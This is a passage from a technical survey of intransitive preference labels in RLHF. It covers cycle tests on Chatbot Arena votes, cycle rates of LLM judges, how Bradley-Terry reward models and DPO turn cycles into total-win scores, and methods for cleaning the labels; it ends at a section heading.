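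The 75% and 95% rows have similar cyclic shares, although the cycle sum in the 95% row is twice as large, because a lopsided pair also increases the share's denominator. If all the labels for a pair agree, its log odds are infinite, so Xing adds half a win to each side before calculating them.

The decomposition can detect cycles that a count of triples misses when some pairs are unlabelled. For example, if five responses are compared only in a ring, no triple has all three pairs labelled, but the preferences around the ring can still have a cyclic part.

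### Simulating the noise

Estimated win rates contain sampling error, so the cyclic part is almost never zero, even for data that follow Bradley-Terry. How large it gets by chance depends on the number of loops, the number of labels on each pair and how lopsided the pairs are, so no single threshold suits every dataset. The parametric bootstrap gives a threshold for each dataset.

The developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to the real labels and treats those scores as true. The developer then simulates new labels from the probabilities the scores imply, with as many labels on each pair as in the real data, and calculates the cyclic share of the simulated labels. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of cyclic shares to expect when there are no real cycles. The p-value is the fraction of simulations whose cyclic share is at least as large as the observed one. The same procedure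 works for a count of cyclic triples.

The simulation draws every label independently, but real labels may not be independent. If one annotator with unusual taste supplies half the labels for a pair, that pair's win rate varies more than it does in the simulation. The test will then report cycles too often. Redrawing annotators along with their labels would fix this, if the dataset records who gave each label.

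### The Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied this procedure to a public set of 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena. The items are models, not single responses. In each vote, a user compares two models' responses to a prompt that the user wrote, and the test pools these votes over many users and prompts.

Xing dropped the ties, kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest group of models that these pairs connect. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, about a quarter of the original total. The cyclic share was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulations without real cycles, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. The p-value is 0.008, so about 16 simulations reached the observed share.

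A second test, using the likelihood-ratio statistic, led to the same conclusion. This statistic measures how much better the votes fit when each pair has its own win rate than when the rates must come from scores. With 43 independent loops, chance alone should produce a value of around 43. The observed value was 70.6, with a p-value of 0.007. This shows that the result doesn't depend on how one measures the misfit, though it isn't independent confirmation because both statistics use the same votes.

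The misfit is small and probably acceptable for a leaderboard. Xing proves that when log odds are modest, the information lost by using scores is about one eighth of the weighted squared size of the cyclic part. For the Arena votes, this rule predicts a loss of 0.0038 bits per vote, and the actual loss was 0.0034. Subtracting the part that noise explains leaves about 0.0013 bits. By the same rule, that corresponds to an error of about 0.09 in the log odds of a typical pair, or two percentage points if the two models are evenly matched.

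There is evidence that the cyclic part as a whole is larger than expected, but not that any particular triple of models forms a cycle. The most extreme triple was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given the number of triples.

The result remained significant with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) and with a minimum of 200 (p = 0.008). The treatment of ties mattered more. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06, and with a threshold that also admitted sparsely compared pairs, the excess was no longer significant. Xing attributes this to half-wins pulling all the log odds towards zero, which dilutes the signal. Another possible reason is that half-wins vary less than whole wins, so a simulation that draws only wins and losses would overstate the noise and make real cycles harder to detect. Even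 so, ties are 31% of the votes and the finding depends on how they are treated, so it is less secure than the p-value of 0.008 suggests.

Pooling could also produce the whole effect even if nobody has cyclic preferences. Suppose model A beats model B 95% of the time on coding prompts and 50% on writing prompts, while B beats model C 50% of the time on coding and 95% on writing. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly within each kind of prompt, A beats C 95% of the time on both. In an equal mix of the two kinds, A beats B 72.5% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. From those rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 87% of the time, not 95%. The cycle sum is −1.0, even though one score per response would fit the win rates exactly on every prompt.

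Xing notes that the test is also limited because it takes as given which pairs the platform chose to compare. The test is good evidence against a single score per model on Chatbot Arena. But a reward model scores each response to each prompt separately, and the Arena result provides very little evidence about whether that works.

### How often LLM judges form cycles

LLM judges are easier to test than people because a developer can have one compare every pair in both orders as often as necessary. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for comparing language models. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the responses of three models at a time. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each response.

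Their hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts violate transitivity. They count an averaged probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Each verdict can be a win, a loss or a tie, so there are 27 possible patterns. Of these, 14 violate transitivity, but only two are cycles. For example, A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C is a violation but not a cycle.

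Most of the violations involved ties like these. GPT-4-Turbo's violation rate was between 4.0% and 8.5%, depending on which models it was comparing, but fell to between 0.25% and 2.9% without the tie band. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, fell from between 21% and 23% to between 0.25% and 2.0%, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's. Its rate was much higher with the tie band because it strongly preferred one position, so averaging over both orders left many of its verdicts close to 50%.

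The soft measure of Xu and colleagues predicts the win rate of each pair from the other two pairs under Bradley-Terry, compares the prediction with the observed rate using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and averages over the three pairs. In log odds, the gap between prediction and observation is the size of the cycle sum for all three pairs, so the soft measure is essentially the cycle sum on a probability scale. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the hard measure treats a 49% win rate for A over C the same as 0%, while the soft measure gives 0% a higher score.

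On this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 and GPT-4-Turbo between 0.11 and 0.14. The formula averages the divergences over repeated judgements instead of averaging the win rates first, so position bias can raise the soft score even when it cancels out in the final verdict. This would explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo does so badly on the measure while producing so few true cycles.

Two later studies used newer judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* tested three of them on long answers, taking the majority of three calls at temperature 0 (a setting that makes the output nearly deterministic). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare four responses to each prompt from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and counted the sets that contained any cycle. These rates are not comparable with each other until one knows what a coin-flipping judge would score:

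| Study | Judge | Rate | What the rate counts | Coin-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25–2.9% | cycles among three responses | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.25–2.0% | cycles among three responses | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% | cycles among testable triples | 50% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | cycles among testable triples | 50% |
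| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | cycles among testable triples | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 5.0% | sets of four with any cycle | 62.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | sets of four with any cycle | 62.5% |

The coin-flip rates assume that there are no ties and that *LFQA-HP-1M* left out every triple in which the first two results had ruled out a cycle. If it did, and if the order of the pairs was arbitrary, its three rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. Without ties, a set of four that contains a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0% for sets of four corresponds to between 1.25% and 2.5% of triples. All these judges therefore form cycles in roughly 0 to 6% of triples.

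Liu and colleagues attribute these cycles to random error, but their noise model assumes this and the cycle rates don't test it. The assumption is at least plausible, because a little error is enough. A judge with a firm ranking would produce cycles in 5.0% of sets of four if it erred independently on 1.7% of comparisons, and in 8.2% if it erred on 2.9%. A developer can check by running the same comparisons again. Random errors will produce cycles in different places each time, so a cycle that keeps recurring reflects a consistent pattern in the judge's choices.

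A low cycle rate also doesn't mean that a judge is right. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, all three judges agreed with human preferences on 68% to 69% of pairs, although one had three times the cycle rate of another.

### What makes a judge more or less consistent

Judges produce more cycles when the responses are close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's hard rate was 4.0% when the three models differed clearly on the AlpacaEval leaderboard and 8.5% when all three were close. Random error would produce the same pattern, since a judge is more likely to make a mistake on a close pair. The pattern therefore does not help identify the cause.

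Position bias also affects the number of violations. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by between 17% and 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations because it turned biased verdicts into ties, which can also form violations.

Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, because violations also occurred on instructions where the judge's preference was the same in both orders for all three pairs. Among the three closely matched models, however, the 217 instructions of this kind had only one violation, while the other 588 had 67. For this judge and these models, nearly every violation involves order effects or uncertainty.

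With the same closely matched models, asking the judge to reason before answering raised violations from 68 to 153, and from 23 to 47 without the tie band, although the verdicts agreed across orders more often. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that written reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities towards certainty, which may explain the increase. On RewardBench, reasoning reduced the average spread of GPT-4o's pairwise judgements from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a judge is almost certain in both orders, its two verdicts usually agree, but if they conflict, they average to almost exactly 50%. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning made severe position bias more common.

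Their results also suggest averaging the probabilities from the two orders before picking a winner, rather than picking a winner in each order and calling a disagreement a tie. For Llama 3.1 8B with written reasoning and a tie option, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, because the stronger of two conflicting preferences was often right. Averaging first should also leave fewer ties that can form violations.

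Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of questions about the response barely reduced violations, from 68 to 64 with the tie band, and left them at 23 without it. Xu and colleagues also report that letting a judge declare ties increases violations, but this depends on whether the tie band is applied. When they added a tie option to the prompt with written reasoning, violations fell from 153 to 144 with the tie band and rose from 47 to 92 without it.

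Liu and colleagues found that, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, one prompt led to cycles in 2.3% of sets and another in 6.7%. The prompt with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate, at 76.8% against 85.7%. Cautious prompts produce more ties, which cannot be part of a cycle under the paper's definition.

Scoring each response separately normally prevents cycles, but Wang and colleagues point out that a judge's scores can be distributions, and that some ways of comparing distributions allow cycles. Suppose a judge is unsure how to score each response from 1 to 9 and considers three scores equally likely: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If the developer prefers the response more likely to get the higher score, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9. Comparing average scores avoids the cycle because all three averages are 5.

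Most of this inconsistency disappears when developers use judges to rank whole models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and both orders averaged, Xu and colleagues found no majority cycle in any of the 1,140 triples among 20 models. They found one cycle when they used a single call in random order. In their example of a milder violation, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won only 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The cycle sum is −0.19, with a standard error of about 0.13 if each of the 805 instructions counts as one vote, so this example alone could be noise.

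### Human annotators and single responses

None of these results measures how often a person's preferences between single responses form a cycle. The Arena test compares whole models and pools many people, and the other rates are for software. The closest human evidence in the earlier sections comes from choices among gambles, college applicants and budget splits.

A direct test would use the design described earlier, in which one annotator compares all three pairs for a prompt and repeats some of them. The test would need about 700 triples, or 2,100 labels before any repeats, to distinguish with reasonable confidence between an actual cycle rate of 20% of triples and the 16% that slips alone produced in the earlier calculation.

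## What a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from inconsistent labels

Developers seldom test for cycles in the labels before they train a reward model, and the training procedure doesn't detect them. It assigns every response a score even when no set of scores can reproduce the labels. In that case the scores still measure something, but not always what the developer wants.

### Only total wins count

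During training, each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. The scores settle when these pushes balance, which happens when the model predicts the right total number of wins for every response. If $n_{ij}$ labels compare responses $i$ and $j$, and $i$ won a share $p_{ij}$ of them, then for every response $i$

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won. The fit therefore uses only the number of labels on each pair and each response's total wins, and ignores which opponents a response beat. Suppose ten labels flip on each pair, so that A gains ten wins against B, B gains ten against C and C gains ten against A. Each response also loses ten wins, so the totals and the scores stay the same, although the cycle sum changes.

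If every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry model's scores rank the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the others. The fitted model predicts the same total number of wins for each response as the labels show. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its total is also higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for reward models in 2024.

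A response that won every comparison is an exception because it has no finite best score. Raising its score always improves the fit, so the score keeps growing until training stops.

Xing proves that when the log odds are modest, the fitted scores nearly equal the least-squares scores from the Hodge decomposition, with an error that shrinks with the cube of the log odds. The fit is a projection, so it keeps the part of the log odds that scores can represent and discards the cyclic part. When all pairs have the same number of labels, each response's score is its average log odds against all the responses, counting its log odds against itself as zero.

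### A pure cycle disappears

Suppose response A beats response B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Every response has an average win rate of 50%, so the model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, as it would if labelers could not tell the responses apart.

Recording each label takes 0.918 bits on average using the true rates and a full bit using the model's even split, so the fit loses 0.082 bits per comparison. Xing's one-eighth rule, which is accurate for smaller log odds, gives a loss of 0.087 bits. A predictor that accounted for the cycle would be right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the reward model.

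### Winning both comparisons and coming second

A fit can also go wrong when the majorities form a clear ranking. In an example from Xing, the log odds are 1 unit for A over B, 1 unit for A over C and 5 units for B over C. A wins both its comparisons, but its average is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67 units. B's average is (−1 + 5 + 0)/3, or 1.33 units, so B gets the top score because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

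With a unit of 0.4, these are the win rates from the earlier example of uneven attention. An exact fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0:

| Result | In the labels | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 47% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |
| B beats C | 88% | 75% |

Each predicted win rate is off by 13 percentage points, but the model still predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons and B wins 40 + 88 = 128, and the predicted totals are the same.

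In Xing's account, A is the best response, but collecting more labels in the same proportions would make the developer more confident that B is.

Changing the proportion of labels on each pair can reverse the result. If the developer collects 150 labels on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, A wins 90 + 60 = 150 comparisons and B wins 60 + 88 = 148. A now gets the top score, although nobody's preferences have changed. If scores fitted the labels exactly, the number of labels on each pair would affect only the precision of the estimates.

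### An extra response that reverses the order

Suppose annotators prefer response B to response R 60% of the time. With only these two responses in the dataset, B's score is 0.41 higher than R's. A developer then adds a third response, G, which loses to R 95% of the time and to B 55% of the time, and collects equal numbers of labels on all three pairs.

B still beats both of the others, but R now has a higher average win rate (67.5% against B's 57.5%) because it beats G so easily. An exact fit puts R 0.29 above B and predicts that R will beat B 57% of the time, but annotators choose R over B only 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ in the training objective and a starting model that produces B and R equally often, the optimal policy changes from producing B 58 times as often as R to producing R 19 times as often as B.

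A decoy can work this way even if no annotator sees three responses together. G could be a botched version of R, so that nearly everyone who compares the two prefers R, while B is so different from G that the two are hard to compare, as with Savage's pony and bicycles.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced this reversal in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They simulated a population in which 40% of people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other 60% rank blue first, red second and green last. They drew 2,048 pairwise labels from it, trained a reward model on them and then trained Gemma to name a favourite colour. Gemma almost always answered blue when the labels covered only red and blue, but almost always answered red when they also covered green. A method that aims for a maximal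 lottery, a game-theoretic alternative to the highest score, chose blue both times.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong answer because a majority ranks blue first. One could defend red as a compromise, since everybody ranks it first or second while two people in five rank blue last. But the answer also depends on whether green is in the dataset, which is harder to defend. Green is nobody's first choice, and in real preference data the developer's sampling determines which weak responses annotators see.

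### Near-duplicates

Text makes it easy to add responses, because most answers have many near copies. Xu and colleagues, whose pet example illustrated vote-splitting between "cat" and "feline", work out when this misleads a reward model. They suppose that there are two kinds of people and two kinds of response, and that each person likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of that kind. Annotators pick a favourite from sets of $k$ responses, which the starting model generates. If it writes the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$, the reward model favours the minority's kind whenever the majority's share of the population is below

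$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k}.$$

This threshold is the average share of majority-kind responses in the sets that contain both kinds. For sets of four and $\zeta=80\%$, it is 66%. A 60% majority therefore loses, because its votes are spread over more responses than the minority's. Improving the starting model makes this worse, because the model then writes more responses of the kind most people want, which splits their votes further.

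Pairs avoid the problem because a pair that contains both kinds of response has one of each. Setting $k=2$ makes $F$ exactly 50%, so the kind that a majority prefers, however small the majority, gets the higher score. Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual pairwise pipeline. In their experiment, the reward model chose the preferred response in about 70% of tests after training on pairs, and in fewer than 50% after training on sets of four. The experiment used a single question about Oppenheimer, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators.

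They suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, but this may not help if annotators name only a favourite. In one of their examples, the set has two responses of the kind that 60% of people prefer and one of the other kind, so they get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. If each choice is counted as a win over the two rejected responses, the minority's response still wins 4 out of 7 comparisons with each of the others. A full ranking would avoid this.

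Near-duplicates also explain why inclusive learning fails even on pairs. The method is meant to make the policy's outputs reflect the spread of preferences in the population, and it scores each response by the log of its probability. If 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings to one with 100, and all wordings of an idea are equally likely, the fitted policy expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this effect to favour long responses, because they can be worded in more ways.

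Near-duplicates don't harm the standard pairwise method in their model because scores fit the model's pairwise win rates perfectly. When scores don't fit perfectly, copies can change the ranking in pairwise data too. In the earlier dataset, B came first although A won both its comparisons. Suppose the dataset also contains an exact copy of A that splits evenly with A. A's average win rate becomes (60 + 60 + 50)/3, or 56.7%, and B's becomes (40 + 40 + 88)/3, or 56.0%. A and its copy now share the top score.

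### Richer representations expose more cycles

In the examples above, each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates the score from an embedding, a numerical representation of the text, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the representation affects the misfit. In their model, every annotator follows Bradley-Terry with personal scores, so any cycle comes from pooling people who disagree. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled win rate for a pair and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ the reward model's prediction. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the representation cannot distinguish from this one. The reward model's excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows every pooled win rate, is then exactly

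$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the loss from treating different responses as if they were the same. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the preferences that remain visible are from fitting scores. Dong and colleagues prove that, if the predictions stay within certain limits, the agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average, over triples, of the squared cycle sum times $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ for the most lopsided pair in the triple. The factor $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ is never more than a quarter.

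The two-thirds cycle illustrates both embedding loss and agreement cost. Its three responses differ on two yes/no features. A representation that uses only the first feature merges two of the responses. The третий response beats one of the merged pair two-thirds of the time and loses to the other equally often, so on average it splits evenly with them. The cycle is then hidden, and the whole 0.082 bits is embedding loss. A representation that uses both features has no embedding loss, but it shows the full cycle, and the same 0.082 bits becomes agreement cost.

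Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). One person's ratings or rankings cannot contain a cycle, so the cycles in the joke and sushi data come from disagreement between people. As the number of dimensions in the representation increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they take as a sign that representations can be too rich.

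The decomposition does not support that interpretation for the best-fitting scores. If each representation contains all the information in the smaller ones, a reward model using a richer representation can produce any scores that a smaller one allows. Its best total loss therefore cannot be higher, and the agreement cost cannot rise by more than the embedding loss falls. A real increase in total loss must have another cause, such as too little data or incomplete training. Developers still have reason to use rich representations, but a larger reward model will not remove a cycle in the preferences, though a small one may hide it.

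### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, but it still gives every response a score. That score is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which measures how much more likely the policy $\pi$ has made response $y$ than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because these are single numbers per response, their differences add up to zero around every loop, just like a reward model's.

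Xu and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimal policy as fitting a reward model and then training a policy on its scores, if the best-fitting scores exist and both stages reach their optimum. The worked cases therefore also apply to DPO. After developers add G to the dataset, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ also favours R over B by 19 to 1. In practice the two methods can differ, because neither reaches its optimum exactly and the policy may generalise from the labels differently from a reward model. Dong and colleagues extend their decomposition to DPO, and in their experiments the embedding loss and agreement cost moved in the same directions as with a reward model.

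### The case for Bradley-Terry

Reward models built this way have been very useful in practice, which is hard to explain if the failures above are common. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how developers collect labels. They show that when at most one annotator labels each comparison, as is usually the case, the reward model gives the top score to the Condorcet winner (the response that beats every other response), if there is one, even if the labels contain cycles among the other responses.

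When each pair has only one label, raising the score of a response that beats every other response always improves the fit. A single label does not record the margin of a win, so narrow wins cannot move that response out of first place.

However, the result concerns the labels in the dataset, which may differ from the population's preferences. In the example with B, R and G, the population's Condorcet winner is B. If the developer collects one label on each pair, B wins both its comparisons 33% of the time (0.60 × 0.55), and R wins both of its own 38% of the time (0.40 × 0.95). Fitted to these labels, the reward model puts R first more often than B.

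Most training sets also have only two responses per prompt. The Condorcet winner is then the response the annotator chose, and it is guaranteed only to outscore the rejected one. A reward model has to generalise beyond such pairs. If it treats responses to thousands of prompts as similar, it in effect pools many annotators' labels, and its scores may again depend on total wins. How closely a large neural network follows this pattern has to be tested empirically.

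If several annotators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single majority label before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat, so a Condorcet winner comes first. With enough votes, this would put B above R, because B beats both other responses and the size of R's win over G no longer counts. With three votes per pair, B would win both majorities only 37% of the time, so majority labeling helps little with a small panel. It also gives a 95% preference and a 55% preference the same label, which discards information a developer may want.

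A second defence is that the misfit in real data may be small. In the Chatbot Arena votes, scores lost about 0.0013 bits per vote after Xing's correction for noise, around one sixtieth of the loss from the two-thirds cycle. Those votes compare whole models, so they don't establish whether preferences between single responses fit scores equally well. If they do, a different preference model could improve average predictions only slightly.

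### A small average misfit at the top of the ranking

The average misfit weights every label equally, but policy training concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. A reward model can therefore predict almost every comparison well and still train the policy toward the wrong response.

Suppose a prompt has 20 responses, and all but two, R and B, are equally good. R beats each of the 18 ordinary responses 80% of the time, B beats each of them 75% of the time, and B beats R 60% of the time. B is the only response that beats every other one more than half the time. But if all 190 pairs have the same number of labels, an exact Bradley-Terry fit gives R a reward 0.19 higher than B's, because R does better against the ordinary responses.

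The average loss is 0.0004 bits per comparison, less than a third of the corrected Arena figure. The model mispredicts the majority preference on one of the 190 pairs, but that pair determines which response ranks first. A developer who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score will choose R whenever R and B are both available. With $\beta=0.1$ in the training objective, the optimal policy raises the odds of R against B by a factor of 7, and with $\beta=0.05$ by a factor of 47.

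Collecting new labels on the trained policy's outputs could correct this. The policy would now produce R and B much more often than the other 18, so a larger share of the comparisons would be between those two, and a new fit could put B first. But repeated training may not reduce the misfit. Dong and colleagues show that when a policy shifts towards high-scoring responses between rounds, the share of triples that form cycles can rise or fall, depending on whether those responses are the ones in cycles.

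Optimisation can also turn a tie into a firm preference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran their colour experiment with a population divided equally among three rankings that form a cycle, so that each colour wins two-thirds of the time against one of the others. Red, green and blue should then have equal scores, but with 2,048 labels the fitted scores of two colours would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance. At $\beta=0.1$, this gap changes the odds between two colours by a factor of only 1.8, but at $\beta=0.01$ it changes them by a factor of about 400. In the experiment, the policy trained on the reward model's scores ended up always answering green, even though two-thirds of the simulated population preferred red to green.

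## Cleaning the labels or modelling the cycles

A Bradley-Terry model averages cycles away, whether or not they matter. A developer who finds cycles in the labels can instead change or reweight the labels until a single score per response describes them well, or train a model that can represent the cycles. A cycle is a measurement error to remove if it comes from inattention or from the way the screen presented the responses, but it is information about what people want if it comes from real disagreement or real trade-offs.

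### Which cycles to keep

One argument for cleaning is that cycles reveal random errors. Liu and colleagues, who measured cycle rates in LLM judges, argue that cycles in judgements on a single criterion are usually mistakes. On this view, transitivity can be used to check every label without collecting more data, because if A beats B and B beats C, that is evidence that A should beat C.

An older argument from philosophy, the money pump, applies even to cycles that a person endorses. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. After the three swaps, they have A again and less money.

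Neither argument shows what to do when annotators are individually consistent but disagree with each other. In the earlier Condorcet example, three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the developer breaks the cycle by deleting the majority preference for C over A, annotator 1's ranking remains. Deleting the preference for A over B leaves annotator 2's ranking instead. Either deletion overrules two of the three annotators on one pair, and the labels give no basis for choosing which pair.

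Trade-offs within one person are harder to classify. One of Tversky's students called his own cycles a mistake but still thought the rule behind them was reasonable. A developer could keep the cycles because the student found the rule reasonable, or remove them because his first reaction was to call them a mistake.

The labels alone are often not enough to tell whether a cycle comes from disagreement between annotators or from the order in which they saw the responses. Suppose annotators find all three responses equally good, but the software always shows A before B, B before C and C before A. If coming first adds 0.69 to a response's log odds, the labels will have the same two-thirds majorities as the Condorcet example. Only a cycle that comes from disagreement is worth keeping, but identifying it requires new labels with the order reversed.

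Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting annotators' answers by type before combining them. They would exclude or down-weight answers with no opinion behind them, improve the questions where people make up their minds on the spot, and fix the form where it caused the answer. They would train on genuine preferences, including those on which people disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be measurement artefacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They called this a constructed preference because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

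This sorting depends on the researchers' judgement of the content as well as on the scores. They assume that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so, unsurprisingly, they classified every inconsistency on generic content as a non-attitude. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so finding only one genuine preference among them is weak evidence about labels in general.

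Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model, with a reliability setting for each annotator, could not handle all four types at once, because it would not distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. An answer with no information should get less weight, while one that depends on the wording calls for a better question.

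### Deleting the labels that form cycles

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, clean the labels used to train an LLM judge. Their method has four steps:

1. A stronger model compares every pair of responses to a prompt in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
2. An algorithm finds the groups of responses that are connected in a loop, so that a chain of wins or ties leads from any member to any other and back.
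3. Within each group, the method discards the original results and ranks the responses by their number of wins, with ties where the numbers are equal.
4. It keeps only the original labels that agree with the new ranking.

A response that beats every other one never belongs to a group, so the filter cannot demote it. But in a pure cycle of three, each response has one win, so the new ranking is a three-way tie. If the judge had to pick a winner each time, none of its six verdicts matches the tie, so the filter deletes them all.

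With Qwen2.5-Max as the stronger model, the filter removed about 20% of the labels. Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full or the filtered data. Their measure of intransitivity, the share of responses that belong to a looped group, fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the labels had almost no effect on average, so the drop did not come simply from using less data.

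The 64.3% includes more than cycles, so it is not comparable with the 0 to 6% of triples that formed cycles in the earlier tests of LLM judges. If A beats B, B beats C, and the verdict on A and C changes with the order in which they are shown, all three responses count as intransitive although there is no cycle of wins. Much of the 64.3% may therefore reflect position bias. The filter also removes position bias directly, because at most one of two conflicting verdicts on a pair can agree with the new ranking. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from removing cycles, because it lacks a comparison with a filter that deletes only those conflicting verdicts.

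A model trained on labels that fit a ranking should produce fewer cycles, so lower intransitivity is not evidence of better judgement. Agreement with human annotators is a better measure, and it rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test had about 650 questions, so the model agreed with annotators on roughly four more.

Liu and colleagues repair the labels during training instead. For each prompt, an LLM judge compares every pair in a small set of responses. Their method then looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the judge's verdicts as possible. It ignores the contradicted verdicts and gives each response a reward equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

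This can recover information that win totals lose. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each. D's win over A is the only single verdict whose removal breaks every cycle. Once it is removed, the rewards become 2, 1, −1 and −2, which match the true order. Finding the best order is slow for large sets, so Liu and colleagues use a shortcut, which can pick a worse order when responses are tied.

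The same procedure produces a false ranking when the cycle is real. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, dropping any one verdict breaks the cycle, so the choice is arbitrary. If the method drops C's win over A, the rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A consistent judge who ranked the responses A, B, C would have produced 2, 0 and −2. Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread before training, which makes the two cases identical. Training then pushes the policy towards A as strongly as if A had beaten both other responses, whereas plain win totals would not have pushed it at all. Over many prompts these arbitrary choices should roughly cancel out, but they add noise to the training.

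The reported gains are small. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with their method and several alternatives. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, their method scored 52.9 and the best alternative scored 52.0, each with a margin of error of 1.1. The lead was clearer on WritingBench, where the scores were 8.56 and 8.44, with margins of 0.05 and 0.04. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, their method was slightly behind on WritingBench. It had the best average rank for both models, which suggests a modest benefit, but the gains do not show that the dropped verdicts were random errors.

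### Repairs that spread

In a model with one score per response, changing the labels on one pair also changes predictions for other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this effect is largest when preferences are nearly unanimous. In their example, C beats B only 2% of the time. If a trained model gives A a 98.01% chance of beating C, it must predict an even split between A and B. Raising A's chance of beating C to 99.99% raises its chance of beating B to 99.5% under their formula (the paper prints 96%).

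Cleaning can cause this kind of change. If 98 of 100 annotators prefer A to C, a developer might treat the two dissenting labels as slips and delete them. The remaining labels for that pair then no longer limit how far A's score can rise. Labels comparing A directly with B would limit the scores, but in most preference datasets each response appears in only one comparison. The analysis is purely theoretical, and in practice training usually stops before scores become extreme.

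### Counting suspicious labels less

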